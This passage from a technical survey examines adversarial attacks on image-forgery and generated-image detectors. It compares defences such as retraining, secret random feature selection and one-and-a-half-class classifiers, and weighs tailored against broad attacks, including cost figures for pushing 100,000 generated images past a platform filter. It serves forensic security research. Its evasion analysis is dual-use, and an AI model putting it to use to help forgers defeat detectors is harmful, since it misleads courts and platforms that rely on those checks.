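Retraining improved the results for most of the attacks that the detector had not seen, and lowered its score on unattacked images by only 0.01. Some of this improvement is less surprising because the block-hiding attack contains a median filter, and rotation computes new pixels in much the same way as shrinking does. The improvement was smaller when the interpolation method was different, and Barni and colleagues had to add examples of nearest-neighbour shrinking to raise the AUC for that attack to 0.92. Retraining made the detector worse on images altered by local contrast enhancement.

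The final detector's AUC on unattacked images fell from 0.99 to 0.92 when about 70% of the test images came from a second collection of photographs. The detector was also weaker when the two quality settings were close together. With a first save at quality 80, its AUC on images with noise removal was 0.79.

An attack that matches the histogram of the coefficients hardly affected this detector even before retraining, with an AUC of 0.98. The attack works against the whole class of detectors that rely on coefficient histograms, but many of this detector's 960 features describe relations between neighbouring pixels or blocks. Adding features from outside a class can be enough to stop an attack on that class. Retraining helped most against laundering and the block-hiding attack.

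None of these attacks used the retrained detector's score, though. An attacker with a copy of that detector can run a new gradient attack against it.

### Repeated attack and retraining

In *Rebroadcast Attacks*, Fan, Agarwal and Farid tested what happens when attacker and analyst keep responding to each other. A forger can photograph a printed or displayed forgery to get a genuine camera file. They used a network that recognises such rebroadcast images, including scans and screen grabs, from blocks of 64 × 64 pixels. It classified 98.6% of the test blocks correctly. A gradient attack then cut the share of rebroadcast blocks it detected from 98.5% to 0.005%, with a mean squared error of about 1.

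In the next round, Fan and colleagues trained a new network on originals, rebroadcast images and the attacked images from the first round, then attacked it. They repeated this for six rounds. Every network recognised more than 97% of each kind of image in its training data, so retraining reduced accuracy on unattacked images by less than two percentage points. But every network failed against the next attack.

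The attacked images from one round often didn't fool the networks from earlier rounds. For example, the second to fifth networks caught most of the images that fooled the sixth. Fan and colleagues therefore also tried attacks that had to fool every network so far, with two different step sizes. The table gives the mean squared error of the attacks:

| Round | Newest network only | All networks so far | All networks so far, smaller steps |
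|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 3.9 | 27.6 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 9.8 | 102.7 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 10.3 | Not run | 1.1 |
| 5 | 12.1 | Not run | 2.1 |
| 6 | 14.7 | Not run | 3.5 |

The analyst seemed to be winning by the third round only because the attack took unnecessarily large steps. Those steps produced an error of 102.7 (a PSNR of about 28 dB), which should be easy to see. With smaller steps, the error was only 3.5 (about 43 dB) after six rounds. This is a good reason to distrust any defence that its designers have tested against only one version of an attack.

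The error did grow about 35-fold over the six rounds, and Fan and colleagues leave open whether further rounds would make it prohibitive. They assumed the attacker had full knowledge of every network. They attacked separate small blocks, and a forger would still have to join these into a whole picture without visible seams.

Retraining therefore works best against attacks already in circulation, whether they target one algorithm or a class of algorithms. It is much less effective against a forger who can obtain the retrained detector. Both experiments predate today's image generators, so their small losses on unattacked images don't indicate how large the loss would be for a detector of generated images.

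### Choosing the features at random

An analyst can also make it harder for the attacker to know which detector to attack. Chen and colleagues (2018) start with a large set of features that can be public, choose a few at random and train the detector on those alone. The attacker doesn't know which features were chosen, so they attack a detector that uses the full set.

For example, a full linear detector uses four features and flags an image if they add up to more than 8. An edited image has the features 5, 3, 2 and 2, which add up to 12. The shortest attack lowers each feature by 1, to 4, 2, 1 and 1, so that the sum is 8 and the image passes. But the analyst uses only two of the features and flags the image if their sum is above 4. Of the six possible pairs, five catch the image before the attack and three still catch it afterwards.

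The defence has a drawback in this example, because one of the six pairs misses the image even without an attack. The example also suggests a way round the defence, since an attacker who lowers every feature by 2 instead of 1 gets past all six pairs.

However, in Chen and colleagues' simulations, going further helped the attacker much less when the features depended on one another, as features computed from the same pixels usually do. The best direction for attacking the full set can then be almost at right angles to the best direction for attacking the chosen features, so most of the extra distortion is wasted. The effect was strongest when they first scaled all the features to a similar range.

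The defence was tested on detectors of median filtering and of a local form of contrast enhancement. The full detectors used 686 SPAM features and made no errors on 600 test images, but an attack on the pixels fooled them every time. The next table shows how often detectors with 20 random features missed edited images, averaged over 100 random choices of features. The range in the last column runs from an attack that stops at the full detector's decision boundary to one that goes well past it.

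| Edit | Missed without an attack | Missed under attack, 686 features | Missed under attack, 20 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local contrast enhancement | 1.3% | 100% | 36 to 55% |
| Median filter, 3 × 3 | 0% | 100% | 29 to 59% |

False alarms remained close to zero. Chen and colleagues conclude that the attacker's chance of success drops from nearly 1 to less than 0.4, but this holds only for the attack that stops at the boundary. The strongest version of the attack still succeeded more than half the time, and it changed the images very little (PSNR above 50 dB). They add that even a 40% chance may discourage a forger for whom failure would be serious. It would not discourage someone who has many forgeries and needs only one to pass.

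Chen and colleagues also considered an attacker who knows about the defence. This attacker trains 50 or 100 detectors, each on a different random choice, and attacks their average. This attack did about as well as the attack on the full detector and never clearly better. They tested it only on the features, not on pixels, and only without the scaling that made the defence stronger. They left other strategies to later work.

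Selecting features at random defends against attacks on one algorithm. It does not protect against a perfect attack on the class of algorithms, because a forgery that matches a real photograph in all 686 features also matches it in any 20 of them.

### Whether a detector can stay secret

Böhme and Kirchner argue that keeping forensic techniques secret is bound to fail. They consider the advantage of secrecy temporary and very uncertain, and disclosure in court would end it.

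Random selection avoids much of this problem. The method, the training images and the full list of features can all be public, as long as the choice of features stays secret. Chen and colleagues compare that choice to a secret key. There are about 10³⁸ ways to choose 20 features out of 686, and if the choice leaks, the analyst can draw another and retrain the detector.

This also makes disclosure in court less damaging. By the time of a trial, the forger can no longer change the disputed image, so the analyst can reveal the features used to test it and draw new ones for the next case. Opposing experts could repeat the test with many other random choices to check that the analyst didn't keep drawing features until one set gave the desired verdict.

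A secret choice of features protects a detector less completely than a key protects a well-encrypted message. Attackers who knew nothing about the choice still succeeded 29 to 59% of the time, whereas someone without the key can't read any of the message. The protection depends less on the number of possible choices than on how differently the resulting detectors behave.

The choice of features is also harder to protect when a detector is in constant use. A website that checks uploads would apply the same features to many images, and forgers could learn from which images get through. Chen and colleagues rule this out by assuming that the attacker can't query the detector, so their results apply better to an expert examining a few disputed pictures than to an automatic filter. Earlier defences against repeated queries gave random answers for images near the decision boundary, but this mainly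 slowed attacks, and it caused extra errors on unattacked images.

### Enclosing the originals

An ordinary two-class detector divides all possible feature values between "original" and "edited", including values found in none of its training images. Suppose a feature lies between 0 and 2 in originals and between 6 and 8 in edited images, and the detector puts its threshold at 4. An attacked image at 3.9 passes as original, and so does one at −50, although neither resembles any known original. If the detector accepted only values from 0 to 2, an attacker would have to shift the feature of an edited image at 6 by 4 instead of 2.

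A one-class classifier draws such a boundary around the examples of a single class. It usually makes more errors on unattacked images than a two-class detector, because it learns nothing about what separates the classes. The one-and-a-half-class classifier, which Biggio and colleagues introduced in 2015, combines the two approaches without relying on examples of attacks. It has a two-class classifier, a one-class classifier for originals and another for edited images. A fourth classifier, trained only on originals, makes the decision from their three scores.

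Barni, Nowroozi and Tondi later applied this design to forensic detectors with SPAM features and reported promising results. Lorch, Schirrmacher and colleagues point out in *On the Security of the One-and-a-Half-Class Classifier* that Barni and colleagues had tested it only with an attack that estimates the gradient by changing one pixel at a time. An attacker with full knowledge could do better, so Lorch and colleagues developed an attack that calculates an approximate gradient directly.

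They found three flaws in the design:

- The three scores can have very different ranges, and the final classifier then largely ignores the smaller ones.
- The final classifier tries to accept as many originals as possible, so its boundary can extend to images that the other classifiers reject.
- It is most confident about images with middling scores, which means that an attacker can get a high final score without fully convincing the other three.

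The second flaw was clear in a test with enlarged images. The classifier for originals had rejected 81 of 100 attacked images that the final classifier accepted as original.

Lorch and colleagues replaced the final classifier with a rule that, in its simplest form, accepts an image only if all three classifiers do. Without an attack, the two-class detector of enlarged images was 100% accurate on the test set, the one-and-a-half-class classifier 99.9% and the version with the new rule 99.8%. The attack succeeded against each 99 to 100% of the time, so the table compares how much the attacker had to change the image, measured as root mean squared error in grey levels. In the first row, the attacked image only has to cross the decision boundary, while in the others it has to score at least as high as the stated share of real originals.

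| Required score | Two-class | One-and-a-half-class | All three must accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just past the boundary | 0.193 | 0.224 | 0.264 |
| 1% of originals | 0.282 | 0.236 | 0.280 |
| 25% | 0.304 | 0.268 | 0.306 |
| 50% | 0.322 | 0.285 | 0.343 |
| 75% | 0.340 | 0.305 | 0.407 |
| 90% | 0.355 | 0.329 | 0.476 |

The one-and-a-half-class classifier was harder to fool than the two-class detector only when the attacker stopped at the boundary. An analyst who rejects doubtful images would have done better with the two-class detector. The new rule did better than both in most rows. But for median filtering, the classifier for originals was only 95% accurate, so the rule had to accept images that this classifier mildly rejected, and the two-class detector was harder to fool at the two lowest required scores.

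All of these changes are very small. A value of 0.224 corresponds to changing one pixel in 20 by one grey level, and 0.476 to changing fewer than one in four. No viewer would notice either change, although Lorch and colleagues argue, correctly in principle, that forcing attackers to add more distortion gives the defender a better chance of noticing.

The choice of features made a larger difference than the choice of rule. Lorch and colleagues also trained a convolutional network to detect enlargement. It was 100% accurate without an attack, but fooling it took a change of only 0.041 at the boundary, equivalent to changing about one pixel in 600 by one grey level. The three classifiers with the new rule required a change more than six times as large. Lorch and colleagues suggest combining several networks under the same rule, but did not test this.

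Drawing a closed boundary around the features of original photographs makes an attack on one algorithm slightly harder, even if the attacker knows everything about the detector. Like random selection, it can't stop an attack that gives a forgery the same features as a real photograph, because those features lie inside the boundary. It may catch some laundered images, since processing can move their features away from those of camera originals. But a genuine photograph processed the same way would also fall outside the boundary, unless the analyst had included such photographs among the originals.

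## What each kind of attack costs and gains the attacker

A forger can prepare an attack for one detector or try to get past many at once. The first kind of attack is targeted by algorithm, or *tailored* for short, and the second is indiscriminate by algorithm, or *broad*. Three arguments concern how the two compare in distortion, chance of success and knowledge. A fourth is that enough tailored attacks add up to a broad one.

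### Breadth costs distortion

An image that gets past every detector in a class also gets past each member of it. So when the analyst adds a detector, the set of images that pass them all either shrinks or stays the same. The least distortion an attack needs is the distance from the forgery to the nearest image in that set, and shrinking the set can't bring its nearest image any closer. The least distortion therefore cannot fall as the class grows. For a forgery x and a class of detectors C, it is

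d(C) = min ‖y − x‖ over all images y that every detector in C accepts

and d(C) ≤ d(C′) whenever C′ contains all the detectors in C.

The linear detector from the earlier examples flags an image if 3a + 4b is above 5. The shortest move that gets a forgery at (2, 1) past it has length 1.00 and ends at (1.4, 0.2). If the analyst adds a second detector that flags an image when 4a − 3b is above 2, it still flags the forgery, which scores 5 on it before and after that move. Getting past the second detector alone takes a move of length 0.60. The two moves are at right angles, so the shortest move past both detectors has length √(1² + 0.6²) = 1.17 and ends at (0.92, 0.56). If a typical original lies at (0, 0), moving the forgery there takes a move of length √(2² + 1²) = 2.24.

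That 2.24 is the furthest the forger ever has to move, however many detectors of these two features the analyst adds, unless a detector is so strict that it flags typical originals. The extra distance each detector adds depends on how much the detectors differ. For example, a third detector that flags an image if a + b is above 2 would catch the untouched forgery but accept (1.4, 0.2), so adding it to the first detector would not make the forger move any further. Böhme and Kirchner quote a conjecture by Popescu and Farid that foiling all detection schemes at once will become increasingly hard as their number grows, and ask researchers to measure how hard.

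The argument compares the best possible attacks, but real attacks are rarely the best possible. In the example, a forger who lowers only b needs a move of 1.25 to pass the first detector. That is longer than the best move past both detectors, and the second detector still catches the result. Published results are also mixed. The general attack by Iuliani and colleagues distorted images less than specialised attacks did when it restored colour patterns, but more when it faked sensor noise.

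Evidence from attacks on detectors of generated images is also mixed on whether better transfer comes with lower image quality. In *Tricking Synthetic Image Detectors with Amortized Generative Attacks*, Awad, Elhady and colleagues (2026) compared two gradient attacks designed to transfer, MIG and MuMoDIG. MIG transferred better but left a lower average PSNR, about 33 dB compared with 36 dB. Nearly all of that gap comes from attacks prepared on SPAI, one of the four detectors. When prepared on the other three, the two attacks were within 0.4 dB of each other, so the comparison is weak evidence for a general trade-off. *Transferable Dual-Domain Feature Importance Attack against AI-Generated Image Detector* (2025) reports an attack that had both the best transfer and the best image quality of those compared.

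The trade-off between success and image quality is clearer when only the attack's strength changes. Eddoubi and colleagues prepared attacks on six detectors and tested them on a seventh. They measured success as the share of AUC the seventh detector lost, so a fall from 0.90 to 0.45 would count as 50%. The average loss was 65% when each pixel value could change by up to 8 grey levels, 79% with 16 and 87% with 32. In their released attacked images, structural similarity (a measure that is 1 for identical images) was 0.85, 0.63 and 0.47 at these three limits. Random noise within the same limits reduced the detectors' AUC by only 10 to 16%, so most of the loss came from the attack rather than from general sensitivity to noise.

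Another objection is that the argument covers only one image at a time. If 1% of originals have features very close to (0, 0), then about 100 of 10,000 uploaded originals would lie there, give or take 10. A forger who moves 200 forgeries to that point triples the number, and an analyst who looks at the whole collection would almost certainly notice. If the forgeries were spread out in the same proportions as originals, they would add only about two images there. A forger with many images therefore has to match the whole range of originals, including some that are further away than the typical one. Tailored attacks have a similar weakness, because they leave many images just past the same boundary.

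### Uncertainty favours breadth

Suppose a tailored attack succeeds 95% of the time on the detector it was built for and 10% of the time on another, while a broad attack succeeds 70% of the time on either. The forger doesn't know which detector the analyst will use, and p is the probability that it is the one the tailored attack was built for. The tailored attack then succeeds with probability

0.95p + 0.10(1 − p)

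which is above 0.70 only if p is above 0.60/0.85, or about 0.71. A forger who is merely inclined to think that the analyst uses a certain detector should choose the broad attack.

The difference is much larger if the analyst uses both detectors and flags an image when either one does. Assuming the detectors' errors are independent, the tailored attack then succeeds 0.95 × 0.10 = 9.5% of the time and the broad attack 0.70 × 0.70 = 49%.

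The argument has three premises. The forger is uncertain about the detector, a tailored attack does badly on other detectors, and a broad attack does fairly well on all of them. The results from Eddoubi and colleagues allow a rough check of the last two. With a limit of 16 grey levels, attacks prepared on one detector reduced its AUC by 94 to 100%, and reduced the AUC of the other six by about 35% on average. Attacks prepared on six detectors reduced the AUC of the seventh by about 82% on average. For a forger who wants the largest expected drop in AUC, the tailored attack is better only if p is above about 0.73, almost the same as in the invented case. The real threshold is probably higher, since a forger who suspects a certain detector would include it in the group.

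The 35% average combines very different results. Attacks prepared on one CLIP-based detector reduced the AUC of the other CLIP-based detectors by 78 to 95%, but reduced the AUC of two convolutional detectors by at most 5.5%. A forger who knows only the detector's family may therefore do better with an attack tailored to that family. The AUC of the retrained version of Wang and colleagues' detector fell by 99% under an attack prepared on a closely related detector, and by 74% under the attack prepared on the other six detectors together.

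The 82% figure may also overstate the broad attack's effectiveness, because the seven detectors had much in common and Eddoubi and colleagues had retrained four of them on the same collection. When they tested images prepared on all seven detectors against five others that had been trained independently, the losses ranged from 20 to 81%, and three of the five lost no more than 25%.

### When the detectors' errors are not independent

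In the invented case, the broad attack gets past both detectors more often than the tailored one, whether or not the detectors' errors are independent. Its success rate against both ranges from 40%, if the errors overlap as little as possible, to 70%, if they overlap as much as possible. The tailored attack's range is 5 to 10%. But the uncertainty grows with the number of detectors. With five detectors and a 70% success rate on each, assuming independence gives 17%, while the true figure could be anywhere from 0 to 70%.

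In practice, detectors from one family tend to fail against the same attacks. Demchenko and colleagues attacked reconstruction-based detectors through the autoencoders of Stable Diffusion 2, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and Flux. An attack on any one of the three autoencoders also worked against detectors that used the other two. Three such detectors therefore protect an analyst less than three unrelated ones would. If the tailored attack in the invented case succeeded on the second detector 90% of the time instead of 10%, it would get past both about 86% of the time, far more often than the broad attack.

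Because these measurements are averages over many images, they show which detectors an attack damages together, but not whether the same images get past all of them, which a forger with a single image would need to know.

A second detector can look for traces of the attack itself instead of doing the same job as the first. *Removing the Watermark Is Not Enough* (2026) studies tools that remove watermarks, the hidden signals that some generators add so that their images can be recognised. Its detectors of watermark removal kept an AUC of at least 0.985 after the images were converted to greyscale, shrunk or processed as on social media, except that social-media processing lowered the AUC to 0.766 for one removal tool. From further tests on a single removal tool, the paper concludes that evading one fixed detector "does not establish forensic stealth".

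### Breadth needs less knowledge

In the classification by Barni and colleagues, an attacker needs to know only the detector's features for a universal attack, and even less for laundering. A forger without access to the whole detector should therefore find a broad attack easier to prepare than a tailored one.

The attacks also differ in what the forger has to know about original photographs. To pass the first linear detector, a forger needs the weights 3 and 4 and the threshold 5, but doesn't need to know anything about originals. To move the forgery to a typical original, the forger can ignore all three numbers but has to know that originals lie around (0, 0). A forger who wrongly believes that they lie around (1, 0) will move the image there, and the second detector will flag it with a score of 4.

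Forgers are often better off using photographs than trying to get a private detector, because photographs are much easier to get and Iuliani and colleagues succeeded with only 100. This advantage shrinks as the number of features grows, because features depend on one another. Suppose features a and b both range from −1 to 1 in originals but are always nearly equal. A forgery at (1, −1) has an ordinary value for each feature, but no original has that combination. With ten features, each divided into ten levels, there are 10¹⁰ combinations, and a million photographs can cover at most 0.01% of them.

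Copying every feature from one real photograph avoids impossible combinations, but the photograph may differ greatly from the forgery. Iuliani and colleagues rejected the idea of starting from the authentic image and making it look like the forgery for this reason. According to Böhme and Kirchner, the forger must also make the file's structure and metadata fit the camera it supposedly came from, which is not trivial because many of the specifications depend on one another.

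Preparing a broad attack on several detectors does not reduce the knowledge a forger needs. Eddoubi and colleagues needed full access to every detector in their group, which is more knowledge than a tailored attack takes. The retraining took up to 18 hours on four high-end graphics processors, and computing the attack took another eight hours. Laundering is the only broad attack that clearly requires less knowledge, but a laundered file supports weaker claims about its origin.

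### Stacking tailored attacks

A forger who has a tailored attack for every known detector can apply them one after another. This amounts to a universal attack only if each attack still works after the next one has changed the image, and if the forger faces no unknown detectors.

The first assumption fails because of the interference that Böhme and Kirchner warned about. They attribute it to the simple image models that typical attacks use, which cover a few properties and leave out how changing one affects the others.

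In the two-detector example, stacking happens to work because the moves are at right angles and neither affects the other detector's score. It fails if the second detector instead flags images where a − b is above 0.9. After the attack on the first detector, the forgery is at (1.4, 0.2), where a − b is 1.2. The shortest move past the new detector leads to (1.25, 0.35), where 3a + 4b is 5.15, so the first detector flags the image again. Alternating the two attacks repeatedly would bring the forgery ever closer to (1.23, 0.33), which is on the boundary of both detectors and only 1.02 from where it started. A small change can therefore get past both detectors, but a forger who applies each attack once doesn't find it.

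Awad and colleagues measured interference of this kind between an attack and later recompression. They trained a network, called Tricker, to alter generated images so that a given detector accepts them. On average, the four detectors caught 90% of generated images without an attack, 55% after JPEG compression at quality 75, and 0.7% after an attack by a network trained against the same detector. When compression followed the attack, they caught 32%, far more than after the attack alone. Compression didn't weaken MIG in this way. The detectors it was prepared on caught 1.6% of its images before compression and 0.5% after it. Interference therefore depends on the particular attacks, and a forger can't assume that adding another one will help.

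Attacks on groups of detectors largely avoid interference by searching for one image that gets past all the detectors together. But this doesn't justify assuming that the known detectors are the only ones. A combined attack is universal only if every detector it leaves out shares the weaknesses of those it includes, and the losses of 20 to 25% on three independently trained detectors suggest that many don't.

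### One photograph in court, 100,000 on a platform

Which of these arguments is stronger depends on whether the forger's gains are, as Barreno and colleagues put it, concentrated on a few images or spread over many. They are concentrated for a forger whose single doctored photograph will go before a court expert, and spread out for one who wants to get 100,000 generated images past a platform's automatic filter.

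The court forger has one attempt and can't change the photograph once it is in evidence. The expert can use several detectors and ask for the raw camera file, which makes laundering a poor choice for the forger. The expert can also use any method that appears before the trial ends. Barni and colleagues criticise retraining detectors on attacked images because of its implicit assumption that the attacker will keep attacking the old detector, but that assumption is correct for a photograph already in evidence.

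All this favours breadth, and the forger can put in the effort because there is only one image to work on. The forger may also benefit from the expert's caution. Böhme and Kirchner allow a forensic algorithm to return "undecidable" when no class is probable enough. If the expert requires 99% certainty and the probability of "edited" is only 90%, the result is "undecidable". That result would be enough for someone accused of forging the picture, but not for someone who needs the court to rely on it.

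The platform forger can live with failures, so the cost per image matters more. Awad and colleagues measured this cost on one graphics processor. Once trained, their network altered an image in 13 milliseconds, whereas MIG had to solve a new optimisation problem for each image. The number of images at which training pays for itself is

N = T / (t_A − t_N), rounded up

where T is the training time, t_A is the time per image for the ordinary attack and t_N is the time per image for the network. The totals for 100,000 images in the table follow from their timings.

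| Detector attacked | Training the network | One image with MIG | Training pays off after | 100,000 images, network | 100,000 images, MIG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D³ | 2.7 hours | 15.78 s | 608 images | 3.0 hours | 18 days |
| GramNet | 0.8 hours | 0.37 s | 7,956 images | 1.2 hours | 10 hours |
| RINE | 2.8 hours | 7.79 s | 1,296 images | 3.2 hours | 9 days |
| SPAI | 3.2 hours | 8.85 s | 1,322 images | 3.6 hours | 10 days |

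Training a network would be a waste of time for one photograph, but it saves days for 100,000 against three of the four detectors. Both attacks are tailored to one detector, so the comparison is about how many images each attack covers, not how many detectors. The network usually also worked on images from generators it hadn't been trained on, which helps a forger who changes generators.

The network was faster, but its attacks transferred less well. Detectors it had not been prepared on caught 68% of its images, compared with 46% of MIG's. If those averages held for the platform's filter, about 32,000 of 100,000 images would get through with the network, 54,000 with MIG and 10,000 with no attack. The platform forger might accept 32,000 after a few hours' work, but the court forger would face a 68% risk of exposure. Some results were far from these averages. In tests on images from unfamiliar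 generators, GramNet caught only 6% of the images from networks trained against RINE, while RINE caught 96% of those from networks trained against GramNet.

Recompression by the platform could remove the network's advantage on an unfamiliar detector. After compression at quality 75, such detectors caught 54.8% of the network's images, compared with 55.1% of compressed images that had not been attacked. MIG still lowered the rate, to 46.4%.

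After a detector update, the platform forger can train a new network in a few hours, but this saves time overall only if the network makes up those hours before the next update. If the platform changed its detector after every 5,000 of the forger's images, training a new network each time would save time against D³, RINE and SPAI but not against GramNet. The court forger can't respond to an update, and so needs an attack that still works after one. If the analyst lowers the threshold of the first linear detector from 5 to 4.5, the tailored forgery at (1.4, 0.2) no longer passes, but one at (0, 0) still does.

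The table below sets out what each kind of attack demands and how long it is likely to last.

| | Tailored to one detector | Prepared on several detectors | Matching the features of an original | Laundering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | The detector or a good surrogate | Several detectors in full | The features, and how they vary in originals | Almost none |
| Effort | Seconds per image, or hours of training and then milliseconds | Obtaining the detectors, and more computing per image | A suitable reference for each image, hard to find when there are many features | One ordinary operation |
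| Distortion | The lowest, if the attack is well made | At least as high at best, often plainly measurable | Up to the distance to a suitable original | Easy to control, but quality is lost for good |
| Coverage | One detector and sometimes its close relatives | The group, and other detectors to very different degrees | Every detector that uses only those features | Many detectors that rely on faint traces |
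| Exposure to a second detector | High if it belongs to another family | Moderate, and hard to predict | None within the class, high outside it | High if the sender claims the file is an original |
| Life after an update | Short, since a new threshold can be enough | Longer if the new detector shares the old weaknesses | Until the analyst adds other features | Until the analyst asks for the original or uses sturdier traces |
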